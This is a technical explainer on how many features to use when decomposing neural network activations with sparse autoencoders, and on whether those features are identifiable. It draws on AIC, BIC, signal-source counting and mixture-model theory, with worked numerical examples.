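# Choosing the number of features in neural network activations, and knowing whether they are unique

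## Activations as sums of a few features, and the two questions this raises

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by analyzing its internal computation. Researchers usually start with activations. An activation is the list of d numbers that one layer of the network produces for one piece of input, such as a word in a sentence. Individually, these numbers are hard to interpret. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model in which a single neuron, or coordinate of the activation, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

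Researchers therefore look for better coordinates, and most current methods assume that an activation is a sum of a few meaningful vectors taken from a long list. An analyst has to decide how long the list should be, and ask whether a quite different list would describe the data just as well. Both questions are older than neural networks, and statisticians also face them when they choose a number of clusters or factors.

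### Superposition and the linear model

The hypothesis behind this work is that a feature, meaning some property of the input that the network tracks, corresponds to a direction in the d-dimensional space of activations, and that a layer may hold more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls the second part superposition. At most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with d. Directions that are only almost perpendicular cause interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. If most features are absent from most inputs, interference is rare enough that the benefit of holding more features outweighs it.

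Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. They trained one to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They considered it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They also noted that superposition makes it harder to know how many features to look for, because one can't simply count neurons when features share them.

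In symbols, the model of an activation x is

x = Dz + b + ε.

The dictionary D is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is an atom, a vector of length one that represents a candidate feature. The vector z holds m coefficients, called latents, which measure how strongly each atom is present in this activation. The vector b is a fixed offset, and ε is the remainder, which may be noise or structure that this kind of sum cannot capture. The width of the dictionary is m, which is usually much larger than d. Sparsity means that only k of the m latents are nonzero, with k much smaller than m.

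*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates sparsity with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The headline involves tennis, two named players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory, but very little else that a text could be about. The model needs sparsity because an activation alone doesn't determine z. Bricken and colleagues used d = 512 and dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms, so each activation gave 512 equations for up to 131,072 unknowns. Infinitely many choices of z solve such a system, and we can hope to single one out only by requiring nearly all latents to be zero.

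### How a sparse autoencoder fits the model

The most common tool for finding D and z is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder subtracts the offset b from the activation and multiplies the result by a learned matrix E with m rows to get one score for each atom. A sparsifying function then sets most of the scores to zero, which gives z. The decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets by gradient descent on a large sample of activations. Bricken and colleagues used eight billion.

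Two sparsifying functions matter most here. The older design uses the ReLU, which replaces negative scores by zero and leaves positive ones alone. Since nothing in the ReLU forces many scores below zero, the training loss carries an extra term, the L1 penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The analyst sets λ, and a larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. Because the penalty grows with the size of each active latent, it also shrinks them all towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with the TopK function, which keeps the k largest scores and discards the others. The loss is then the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² alone, and the analyst sets the number of active latents, k, directly instead of adjusting λ by trial and error.

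The encoder is deliberately simple. Better solvers for sparse codes exist, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot extract. An SAE resembles a layer of the network it analyses, so it should be about as good at separating features.

Many atoms in a trained SAE may do nothing. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has stayed at zero for ten million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). They found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that makes dead latents model the remaining error. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reset dead latents during training to match activations that the SAE reconstructed badly.

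An SAE represents an activation as a sum of several atoms that are available everywhere in the space. A mixture model instead divides the space into q regions and assigns each activation to one of them, or to a few with stated probabilities. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted mixture models to the activations of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. Each region is a Gaussian cloud with its own centre and ten directions of local variation, so an activation is described by its region and its offset within that region. The analyst still has to choose q, and the choice affects what the regions represent. As q grew, Gemma's regions shrank towards single words or tokens, while most of Llama's still covered broad themes at 32,000. The ten directions inside a region are also not unique, because rotating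 them leaves the fitted distribution unchanged. The data can therefore determine only the subspace they span.

### One activation, several codes

Three directions in a plane show that a sum may not determine its parts. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be vectors of length one at angles of 120° to each other, so that d = 2 and m = 3. They add up to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients of a code doesn't change the activation. The activation x = 2a₁ + a₂ can therefore also be written as a₁ − a₃ or as −a₂ − 2a₃. All three codes are exact, and each uses two atoms.

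The ReLU rules out negative latents, which eliminates the second and third of these codes. It still allows 3a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃, which gives the same point, but the L1 penalty disfavors that code because its latents sum to 6 instead of 3. In this small case, the extra assumptions therefore settle the code. However, an encoder that simply measures x along each atom doesn't find it. The scores are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, with a₂ at 0 because of interference from a₁, so only a₁ is left after the ReLU.

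*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions in two dimensions to show when features can be recovered. If only one feature is active at a time, this simple encoder recovers it without error. If all three are active at equal strength, they sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active. When a dictionary meets the spark condition, no two different k-sparse codes (codes with at most k active features) give the same activation. With signed latents, these three directions meet the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

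All this assumes that the dictionary D is known. In practice, the analyst learns D and the codes z together from the activations. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that many pairs of D and z then give the same reconstruction. Even with noiseless data, the analyst can identify the true dictionary only under strong structural assumptions.

### Why fit cannot choose the width

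The number of atoms can't be chosen by minimizing error on the training data, because the lowest achievable error never rises as the dictionary gets wider. Adding an atom whose latent is always zero to the best dictionary of width m leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the best dictionary of width m + 1 is at least as good, and usually a little better. Actual training runs may fall short of the best dictionary, for example because of dead latents, but the criterion is still biased toward wider dictionaries. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one atom for every training activation reproduces the whole sample with k = 1 without explaining any of it.

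Gao and colleagues extend the argument to activations outside the training sample. An infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could have atoms densely covering every direction and reconstruct any activation perfectly, while being in their words "completely structure-less and uninteresting". They also consider it unfair to compare the errors of SAEs with different widths, because a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck. Any such comparison needs a penalty for the extra atoms. Information criteria such as AIC and BIC use one that grows with the number of parameters.

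A sparsity penalty does not by itself limit the number of features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every input is a circle, square or triangle in one of three colours. A dictionary of six atoms, three for colour and three for shape, describes each input exactly with two active latents. A dictionary of nine atoms, one for each combination such as "blue square", does so with one. The nine-atom dictionary is sparser, so an L1 penalty can favour it, although most people would say that the six atoms are the real features. Widening a dictionary can therefore fuse features, as well as replace a broad feature with several narrow ones (feature splitting). Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of width is "subjective" and advise trying several to see which suits the task.

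In practice, developers also treat width as a choice. For *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a set of ready-made SAEs for one of Google's language models, the developers trained dictionaries at four widths from 16,000 to a million, and they generally recommend 64,000 or 256,000. Nobody takes these numbers for a count of what the language model represents. Shi and colleagues formally distinguish width, which is a setting of the method, from the number of features in the network, which remains unknown.

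Counting only the live latents doesn't help much either. When Gao and colleagues changed their training recipe, the share of dead latents fell from as much as 90% to 7%. The number of live latents therefore depends too heavily on the training recipe to be a good estimate of anything in the network under study.

### Unique, reproducible, true

Some differences between two dictionaries do not matter. The order of the atoms is arbitrary, because swapping two columns of D and the matching entries of z leaves Dz unchanged. Their scale is also arbitrary, because doubling an atom and halving its latent leaves Dz unchanged too. Atoms are usually given length one in training, because an SAE with an L1 penalty could otherwise lower its loss by shrinking every latent and lengthening every atom. If latents can be negative, the sign of each atom is arbitrary as well. A dictionary is identifiable if the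 data determine everything about it except these arbitrary choices.

The coloured shapes fail this test even when the analyst knows the correct width. If each input has exactly one colour and one shape, both at a fixed strength, one can add any vector v to the three colour atoms and subtract it from the three shape atoms without changing any of the sums. Infinitely many six-atom dictionaries therefore fit the data, and more data of the same kind would not reduce their number. The data would need more variety, such as inputs with a colour and no shape. In the simplest case, given by Peng and colleagues, two features that always occur together cannot be disentangled. Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that an SAE provides one useful coordinate system and does not reveal "the" unique basis.

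Identifiability depends only on the model and the data, whereas reproducibility is whether two SAEs trained separately on the same activations learn the same atoms. Neither guarantees the other. Even when a single best dictionary exists, training runs that start from different random values may settle on different dictionaries. Runs may also give the same wrong answer every time. If two features are always active together at equal strength, one atom pointing along their sum incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two separate atoms, so repeated runs can be expected to return the merged atom.

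Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, connect the two ideas. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data agree, within a small tolerance, on both the dictionary and the latents, apart from order and sign. They focus on agreement between runs because it can be measured on any network, whereas agreement with the true features can be measured only by someone who already has them. They call reproducibility a prerequisite for truth, since two runs that disagree cannot both have found the network's features. Both runs can still be wrong when they agree, as the merged atom shows.

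The activations alone cannot show whether the network uses a feature. Bricken and colleagues noted that an SAE might pick up structure in the training text that the network does not use. They tested this for an atom that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their tokens but 81% of those on which the atom is active. When they set the atom's latent to zero and ran the remaining layers, the model predicted Arabic characters less well. The SAE's training did not use such effects, so this is independent evidence that the network uses the feature. However, this is an easy case, chosen because a simple rule can identify Arabic script. Such a rule would be hard to write for most of the features they found, such as one for text about fantasy games.

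## How AIC and BIC choose the number of components

Each candidate number of components defines a separate model. A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data, and L̂ is the highest likelihood that any setting of its parameters gives. If the errors are Gaussian with a known variance, −2 log L̂ is the sum of squared errors divided by that variance, plus a constant, so a higher likelihood means a smaller error. (All logarithms here are natural.) Since extra components can only raise log L̂, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) add a penalty to −2 log L̂ for each of the model's P free parameters. The penalties differ in size because Hirotugu Akaike and Gideon Schwarz, who derived the criteria in the 1970s, wanted to estimate different quantities.

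### AIC corrects an optimistic fit

Akaike wanted to choose the model that best predicts new data. The maximized log-likelihood, log L̂, overstates how well a model will predict new data because it is computed on the same data used to fit the parameters.

The size of the bias is easiest to see with a single parameter. Suppose we have N observations from a Gaussian with variance one and unknown mean μ, and we estimate μ by the sample average x̄. The sum of squared deviations from x̄ is smaller than the sum from μ by N(x̄ − μ)², which is 1 on average. The log-likelihood contains minus half the sum of squares, so on the data used for fitting, it is half a unit higher on average at x̄ than at μ. On N fresh observations, the sum of squared deviations from x̄ is larger than the sum from μ by 1 on average, so the log-likelihood is half a unit lower at x̄ than at μ. The fitted log-likelihood is therefore,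 on average, one unit higher than the log-likelihood of fresh data at the same estimate.

With many observations, other parameters behave in the same way, because the log-likelihood is close to a quadratic function near its peak. The bias is then about P units. Gerardos (2025), in *Model selection for stochastic dynamics*, obtains the same result for equations of motion with a random force: each added term contributes one unit to the fitted log-likelihood on average, whether or not it makes the equation more accurate. The corrected estimate is log L̂ − P, which by convention statisticians multiply by −2:

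AIC = −2 log L̂ + 2P.

The analyst chooses the model with the lowest AIC. An extra parameter lowers AIC only if it raises log L̂ by more than one unit.

This derivation holds only when N is large compared with P. For smaller samples, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2026) gives a corrected version that adds 2P(P + 1)/(N − P − 1) to the score. The candidate model must also come close to the distribution that produced the data, or the bias may not equal P. Takeuchi's criterion allows for misspecified models, but according to *Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018), analysts rarely use it because it takes a lot of computation.

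### BIC averages over the parameters

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, asked instead which model is most probable given the data. If all candidates are equally plausible beforehand, this is the one with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over all parameter values θ with a prior density p(θ) as the weight:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ.

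A model with many parameters spreads its prior over a large space. Most parameter values in that space fit the data badly, which lowers the average likelihood unless the extra parameters greatly improve the best fit.

The integral rarely has an exact solution, but Ting derives BIC from it with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the logarithm of the integrand by a quadratic around its peak θ̂. The result is

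p(data | model) ≈ L̂ · p(θ̂) · (2π)^(P/2) · det(A)^(−1/2),

where the P × P matrix A measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the peak. The log-likelihood is a sum over N observations, so A is N times the average curvature per observation, and its determinant grows as N^P. Taking logarithms gives

log p(data | model) ≈ log L̂ − (P/2) log N + terms that do not grow with N.

Dropping the last terms and multiplying by −2 gives

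BIC = −2 log L̂ + P log N.

The penalty reflects how small a share of the prior fits the data well. N observations determine each parameter to within a range proportional to 1/√N, so each parameter shrinks that share by a factor proportional to 1/√N.

Schwarz proved the result for independent observations from an exponential family, such as the Gaussian. His proof assumes that the candidate models are linear subspaces of one large parameter space, with a prior density that is bounded and stays away from zero. Under these conditions, the prior affects only the terms that BIC drops, so the analyst does not need to specify it. The approximation also requires the likelihood to have a single well-curved peak, which singular models, such as mixtures with a surplus component, do not have.

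The same penalty follows from data compression. Suppose a sender transmits the fitted parameters, then the data in a code based on the fitted model. The encoded data have length −log L̂, apart from a constant for rounding the data. The data determine each parameter only to within about 1/√N, so further digits would be wasted, and each parameter takes about ½ log N to transmit. The total is −log L̂ + (P/2) log N, which is half of BIC, so the simplest two-part description length ranks models in the same order as BIC. With an SAE, the sender must also transmit the latents, which changes the calculation.

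### Prediction and the true model

BIC has a larger penalty than AIC when log N exceeds 2, which means from eight observations onward, and the difference grows with N. BIC's main guarantee is consistency, meaning that if the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches one as N grows. AIC is instead guaranteed to be efficient, which means the prediction error of the model it selects approaches the lowest error among the candidates, even if none of them is true.

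Gerardos shows how AIC fails to be consistent by comparing the true model with one that has a single useless extra parameter. Twice the gain in log L̂ then follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. AIC favours the larger model when this value exceeds 2, which happens with probability 15.7% regardless of the amount of data. With ten independent useless parameters, the chance of accepting at least one is about 82%. For BIC the threshold is log N, so the probability for a single parameter is about 3% at N = 100 and 0.02% at a million. In Ting's example, which used data drawn from a mixture of four Gaussians, BIC was lowest at four components and AIC at five.

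BIC is consistent, but it can still be unreliable in some searches. Gerardos points out that it can converge slowly and that its penalty does not depend on how many candidate terms the analyst searched through. He proposes a criterion with a penalty that depends on this number, and in simulations it recovered the exact equations more often than AIC or BIC.

Whether a true number exists matters more for interpretability. Ding and colleagues simulated time series and predicted each value from several preceding ones. The order of a model is the number of preceding values it uses. When the data came from a model of order 3, order 3 predicted best at every sample size from 100 to 3,000. When the data came from a process that no finite order reproduces, the best order rose with the sample size. In a third simulation the true order was 10, but order 10 did not predict best with 100 or 500 observations,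 because it had too many coefficients to estimate well from so little data.

Someone who needs only predictions can accept a model that narrowly beats its competitors. Ding and colleagues warn that interpreting such a model can be severely misleading. Researchers who read components as features want the true model, but nobody has shown that activations come from any of the candidates. If none of the candidates is true, the selected number of components depends on how many activations the researchers collected, as in the second simulation.

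### Counting sources in white noise

Signal processing has a well-studied version of the counting problem. An array of d sensors, such as antennas, records signals from q distant sources, with q smaller than d. Each measurement is

x = As + ε,

where the d × q matrix A describes how each source reaches the sensors, s holds the strengths of the sources at that moment, and ε is noise. This resembles the linear model of activations, with A in place of the dictionary and s in place of the latents. However, s is Gaussian and all the sources are usually active at once. The noise is white, meaning that it is independent across sensors and has the same variance σ² in each.

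The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of x are the variances of the data along d perpendicular axes. In this model, q eigenvalues are larger than σ² and the other d − q are exactly σ². With the true covariance matrix, an analyst could find q by counting the eigenvalues above the lowest value. In a finite sample, the eigenvalues all differ, even those that represent only noise, so the analyst has to decide which differences are due to chance. The older method was a series of significance tests, for which users had to choose thresholds by judgment.

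Wax and Kailath (1983), in *Determining the Number of Signals by Information Theoretic Criteria*, replaced the tests with AIC and with half of BIC, which they called MDL for minimum description length. Let l₁ ≥ l₂ ≥ … ≥ l_d be the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix. For each q, let g be the geometric mean of the d − q smallest ones, and a their arithmetic mean. The two scores are

AIC(q) = −2N(d − q) log(g/a) + 2q(2d − q),

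MDL(q) = −N(d − q) log(g/a) + ½ q(2d − q) log N.

The ratio g/a measures how unequal the supposed noise eigenvalues are. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and equals it only when all the numbers are the same, so the ratio is 1 when these eigenvalues are equal and falls as they spread out. Rescaling all the measurements does not change the ratio, so the analyst need not know σ².

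The ratio comes from the Gaussian likelihood. A model with q sources can match the q largest sample eigenvalues exactly, but it must represent the other d − q with a single noise variance, whose best estimate is a. The log-likelihood contains −N times the logarithm of the product of the model's eigenvalues. For the d − q smallest, this product is a^(d−q) in the model with q sources and g^(d−q) in a model that can match them all. The rest of the log-likelihood is the same in both models, so restricting the model to q sources changes it by N(d − q) log(g/a), which is zero or negative.

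The penalties depend on the number of free parameters. Wax and Kailath used complex numbers, which are convenient for waves, so each eigenvector has 2d real numbers. The model has q of these eigenvectors, q source eigenvalues and one noise variance. Fixing the length and phase of each eigenvector removes 2q parameters, and requiring the eigenvectors to be perpendicular removes another q(q − 1). This leaves q(2d − q) + 1, and the 1 can be dropped because it is the same for every q.

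### A case where the criteria disagree

Suppose five sensors take 100 measurements, and the sample eigenvalues are 6.0, 3.0, 1.4, 1.0 and 0.8. The first two clearly stand out, but the third could be a weak source or a large noise eigenvalue. In the table, the misfit is −N(d − q) log(g/a), which is how much the restriction to q sources lowers the log-likelihood.

| q | Misfit | q(2d − q) | AIC | MDL |
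|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145.6 | 0 | 291.3 | 145.6 |
| 1 | 54.1 | 9 | 126.2 | 74.8 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 16 | 48.1 | **44.9** |
| 3 | 1.2 | 21 | **44.5** | 49.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 24 | 48.0 | 55.3 |

At q = 2, for example, the noise eigenvalues are 1.4, 1.0 and 0.8. Their geometric mean is 1.038 and their arithmetic mean is 1.067, which gives a misfit of 8.0. AIC doubles the misfit and adds 2 × 16, while MDL adds ½ × 16 × log 100 to the misfit itself. AIC is on twice the scale of MDL, so scores are comparable only within a column.

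AIC is lowest at three sources and MDL at two. The third source raises the log-likelihood by 6.8 units and adds five parameters. On the log-likelihood scale, AIC's penalty is one unit per parameter, or 5 in total, which is less than the gain. The MDL penalty is ½ log 100 = 2.3 units per parameter, or 11.5 in total, which is more than the gain.

Whether AIC and BIC disagree depends on the sample size. With the same eigenvalues, both would select two sources if there were 70 measurements and three if there were 200. Activations are real numbers, so the misfit is half as large and the parameter count is q(2d − q + 1)/2, not counting the noise variance. With these changes, each criterion still selects the same number of sources as before in this example.

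### What happens with more data

Neither criterion underestimates the number of sources if the number of sensors stays fixed and N grows without limit. Leaving out a real source groups a larger eigenvalue with the noise eigenvalues, so log(g/a) stays below zero and the misfit grows in proportion to N, faster than either penalty.

The criteria differ when q is too large. Wax and Kailath argued that AIC keeps a positive probability of overcounting however large N becomes, while MDL finds the right number. Their argument for MDL assumed that twice the gain from a superfluous source follows a chi-squared distribution. This is false because a source of zero strength has no direction, and the model that includes it is singular. For the same reason, the figure of 0.157 for one useless parameter does not apply to sources. Zhao, Krishnaiah and Bai (1985) corrected the argument for MDL in *On Detection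 of Number of Signals in Presence of White Noise*.

Zhao and colleagues instead bounded how far the sample eigenvalues can differ from the true ones. They showed that the gain from superfluous sources grows no faster than log log N. Any penalty per parameter that grows faster than log log N but more slowly than N therefore gives the right number, with probability one, once N is large enough. The MDL penalty meets this condition, but AIC's constant penalty does not. The proof allows non-Gaussian data and some dependence between successive measurements, which matters because activations from neighbouring words are neither Gaussian nor independent. It still requires the noise eigenvalues to be equal.

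*On information theoretic criteria for determining the number of signals* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 1990) reports that, with finite samples, MDL tends to underestimate the number of sources when the signals are weak or moderate compared with the noise, while AIC tends to overestimate it even when they are strong. AIC can still work well. It selected the correct numbers of sources, two and three, in Wax and Kailath's two examples, each with seven sensors and 100 measurements.

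### When a source is too weak to detect

Some sources cannot be detected from the eigenvalues, whatever the penalty. *Sample eigenvalue based detection of high-dimensional signals in white noise* (Nadakuditi and Edelman, 2007) explains this with random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. If d and N are both large, the sample eigenvalues of pure noise spread over an interval whose upper edge is σ²(1 + √(d/N))², instead of settling at σ².

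Now add a source, and let λ be its eigenvalue in the true covariance matrix. If

λ > σ²(1 + √(d/N)),

the corresponding sample eigenvalue settles above the edge and is visible. If λ is at or below this threshold, the sample eigenvalue settles at the edge itself, exactly where the largest noise eigenvalue would be without the source. In that limit, no method that uses only the sample eigenvalues can detect it. Methods that also use the directions of the eigenvectors might, if the analyst knows something about the directions to expect. Adding sensors without taking more measurements raises the threshold, because d increases and N does not.

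Sources are harder to detect when their directions are similar. Nadakuditi and Edelman consider two independent sources of equal variance v, whose unit-length directions are separated by an angle φ. They find that both sources are detectable only if v(1 − |cos φ|) > σ²√(d/N). When cos φ is 0.9, the variance must be ten times as large as for perpendicular sources.

MDL can miss sources that are well above the threshold. In *Sample Size Cognizant Detection of Signals in White Noise* (2007), Nadakuditi and Edelman simulated two sources with eigenvalues 10 and 3 in noise of variance 1. With four times as many measurements as sensors, the threshold is 1.5 and both sources are detectable, yet MDL did not consistently find both. With a quarter as many measurements as sensors, the threshold is 3, so only the stronger source is detectable, and MDL found none. The consistency proof does not cover these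 cases because it keeps d fixed. Adding a source raises the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to N, but it also adds about 2d parameters, which increase the penalty by about d log N. If d grows in proportion to N, the added penalty eventually exceeds the gain for a source of any fixed strength.

Nadakuditi and Edelman therefore proposed a criterion that allows for the spread of the noise eigenvalues. It divides the mean square of the d − q smallest eigenvalues by the square of their mean, and compares the ratio with 1 + d/N, the value expected from noise alone. In the simulations, it found both sources in the first case and the one detectable source in the second. They conjectured, but did not prove, that it always finds the number of detectable sources in large samples.

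For the five-sensor example, this ratio is 1.055 for the three smallest eigenvalues, close to the 1.05 expected from noise alone. The full criterion selects two sources, with a score of 6.1 against 15.1 for three. This supports the MDL choice, although five sensors are few for a theory about large arrays. The upper edge of the noise is less conclusive because it depends on whether the eigenvalue of 1.4 is treated as noise when estimating σ². If it is, the estimate is 1.07 and the edge is at 1.60, well above 1.4. If it is treated as a source, the estimate is 0.9 and the edge is at 1.35, just below 1.4.

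### Applying the method to activations

For activations, the threshold is very low. For the eight billion 512-dimensional activations that Bricken and colleagues used, √(d/N) is about 0.00025, so a source is detectable if it raises the variance along its direction by more than about 0.025% of σ². Rare features are still harder to detect, because the covariance matrix averages over all activations. A feature present in a small fraction f of activations, with strength s, adds only about fs² to the variance. If it is present in one activation in a million, s must be about 16σ for the feature to be detectable.

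With so many activations, the white-noise assumption becomes the main difficulty. Nothing in a network's training makes the remainder ε equally variable in every direction. Suppose the two smallest eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix are 1.01 and 0.99. With eight billion activations, treating the larger one as another source raises the log-likelihood by about 400,000 units, while the MDL penalty for its two extra parameters is about 23. If all the eigenvalues differ by at least this much, MDL will select d − 1 sources, the largest number the formula allows, which would show only that the noise is not white.

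Even with perfectly white noise, the method counts dimensions, not features. A d × d covariance matrix has only d eigenvalues, so the method can never return more than d components, and it cannot count features in superposition, where there are more than d of them. Elhage and colleagues' pentagon of five features in two dimensions is an extreme case. If the five features are independent and have equal variance, their combined variance is the same in every direction. The two eigenvalues are then equal, so the method would treat the features as white noise and return zero components.

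The method also can't identify individual features when there are fewer of them than dimensions. If the sources are scaled to have variance one, the covariance matrix of x is AAᵀ + σ²I, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A and I is the identity matrix. Replacing A by AQ, where Q is any rotation of the q factors, leaves AAᵀ unchanged because QQᵀ = I. The Gaussian likelihood depends on A only through AAᵀ, so every rotated version fits equally well, however much data there is. As with the directions inside a region of a mixture model, the data determine the subspace that the columns of A span, but not the individual columns. This is why the parameter count for real data, q(2d − q + 1)/2, is the dq entries of A minus the q(q − 1)/2 angles of a rotation.

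The eigenvectors that span the subspace may not match the features, because eigenvectors are perpendicular and features need not be. For example, if two features have equal variance and directions 60° apart, the two leading eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of those directions, and neither matches a feature. The ambiguity arises because a Gaussian model describes the sources only by their covariance. Sparse latents are not Gaussian, because they are zero most of the time. Rotating them produces mixtures that are zero much less often, so a model that accounts for sparsity can favour one rotation over another.

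## Counting and identifying the components of a mixture

A mixture of several distinct Gaussians is not Gaussian, so its distribution contains more information than a mean and a covariance. For most common families of components, the distribution of a mixture determines every component, and therefore their number. Estimating that number from a sample is harder. The derivation of BIC is not valid when the fitted mixture has more components than it needs, and if the assumed shape of the components is slightly wrong, the estimated number keeps rising as the sample grows.

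### When the distribution determines the components

A mixture with q components has the density

p(x) = w₁g(x; θ₁) + w₂g(x; θ₂) + … + w_q g(x; θ_q),

where the weights w are positive and sum to one, and each θ contains the parameters of one component, such as its mean and covariance. A family of components is identifiable if two mixtures with the same density must have the same components and weights, apart from their order.

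Teicher proved in 1963 that Gaussians in one dimension have this property, and Yakowitz and Spragins extended the result to any number of dimensions in 1968. The one-dimensional result follows from how the tails behave. Far enough to the right, the component with the largest variance dominates all the others, however small its weight. If several components share that variance, the one with the largest mean dominates. The tail therefore determines this component and its weight, and we can subtract it and repeat the process to find the rest. This argument needs the exact density, whereas a finite sample has few points in the tails, so heavily overlapping components can still be hard to separate in practice. *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) lists other identifiable families, including the Cauchy, gamma and Weibull distributions.

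Mixtures of binomial distributions are not always identifiable. Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin, with a 0.3 and a 0.7 chance of heads. We repeatedly draw a coin, toss it twice and put it back. We get two heads 29% of the time, one head 42% and no heads 29%. A bag in which 80% of the coins have a 0.4 chance of heads and 20% have a 0.9 chance gives exactly the same percentages, so we can't tell the bags apart however many times we draw. Tossing each coin a third time would help, because three heads then come up 18.5% of the time with the first bag and 19.7% with the second. In general, a mixture of q binomial components has 2q − 1 free parameters (q chances of heads and q − 1 weights), and it is identifiable only if there are at least 2q − 1 tosses per draw.

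Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) gave more general conditions for mixtures in which several observed variables are independent of each other within each component, as the tosses of one coin are. Three such variables, or groups of variables, are enough if each varies sufficiently between components. If the variables are yes-or-no, 2⌈log₂ q⌉ + 1 are enough for q components, so three are enough for two components and five for four. The result holds generically, meaning that the exceptions are a negligible share of all parameter values. With three or more such variables, the analyst may not need to know the shape of the components in advance. These conditions don't carry over directly to activations, because the coordinates of an activation are usually correlated even within one region.

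### One component too many

A mixture model with more components than necessary can describe the same distribution in many ways, even if the family is identifiable. Wang and Yang (2024), in *Estimating the Number of Components in Finite Mixture Models via Variational Approximation*, give a simple example. The standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), is a mixture of N(0, 1) with weight 1 and N(1, 1) with weight 0, and it is also an equal mixture of two copies of N(0, 1). This doesn't contradict identifiability, which concerns only mixtures of distinct components with positive weights.

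The model αN(μ₁, 1) + (1 − α)N(μ₂, 1) has three parameters. Suppose the data come from N(0, 1). If one component has zero weight, its mean can take any value without changing the distribution. If both means are zero, α can take any value. The true distribution therefore corresponds to three lines in parameter space instead of a single point.

The Fisher information matrix is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood per observation. The distribution stays the same along each of these lines, so the expected log-likelihood is flat there and the matrix has determinant zero. The Laplace approximation behind BIC divides by the square root of a determinant of this kind, so it can't be used here. Statisticians call a model singular if its Fisher information matrix has determinant zero for some parameter values. Factor models with a surplus factor are also singular.

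### An effective number of parameters

In a regular (non-singular) model with P parameters, the share of the prior that fits N data points well shrinks in proportion to N^(−P/2), which gives BIC its penalty.

In the two-component model above, the share shrinks more slowly near the line where the components coincide. The data determine the overall mean, αμ₁ + (1 − α)μ₂, to within about N^(−1/2). A difference between the two means mainly adds variance, in proportion to the square of the difference. The data determine the variance to within about N^(−1/2), so they determine the difference only to within N^(−1/4). With a million observations, that is about 0.03 instead of 0.001. The data do not determine α at all. The share is therefore proportional to N^(−1/2) × N^(−1/4) = N^(−3/4), whereas BIC assumes N^(−3/2).

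Sumio Watanabe developed the general theory in the 2000s. For a wide class of singular models, he showed that

log p(data | model) ≈ log-likelihood of the true distribution − ℓ log N,

apart from terms that stay bounded and, in some cases, a small term in log log N. The number ℓ is the learning coefficient, and it replaces P/2. In a regular model the two are equal. In a singular model, ℓ can be smaller but not larger, provided the prior density is smooth and positive everywhere. For the two-component model, ℓ is 3/2 if the data come from two distinct components and 3/4 if they come from one.

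Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, checked these values by simulation. They computed the marginal likelihood of the two-component model for samples of 50 to 100 observations, with 200 samples of each size. They then plotted twice the log marginal likelihood, relative to the true distribution, against log N, where the theory predicts a slope of −2ℓ. For data from two components with means −2 and 2, the slope was −2.98, close to the predicted −3. For data from a single normal distribution, the slope was −1.62, compared with −1.5 predicted by the theory and −3 from BIC's parameter count.

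BIC therefore penalizes a surplus component too heavily. Moving from one component to two adds two parameters, a mean and a weight, so BIC subtracts an additional log N from the log-likelihood, or 6.9 units at N = 1,000. If the data come from one component, the log marginal likelihood falls by only ¼ log N, or 1.7 units. BIC can still be consistent for mixtures, since many penalties select the right number of components as N grows, but it tends to select too few in moderate samples.

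### Singular BIC

We can't simply replace P/2 by ℓ, because ℓ depends on the true number of components, which is what we want to find. Estimating the distribution first and then looking up ℓ also fails. The learning coefficient jumps from 3/4 to 3/2 when the two means differ at all, and an estimate will almost never make them exactly equal.

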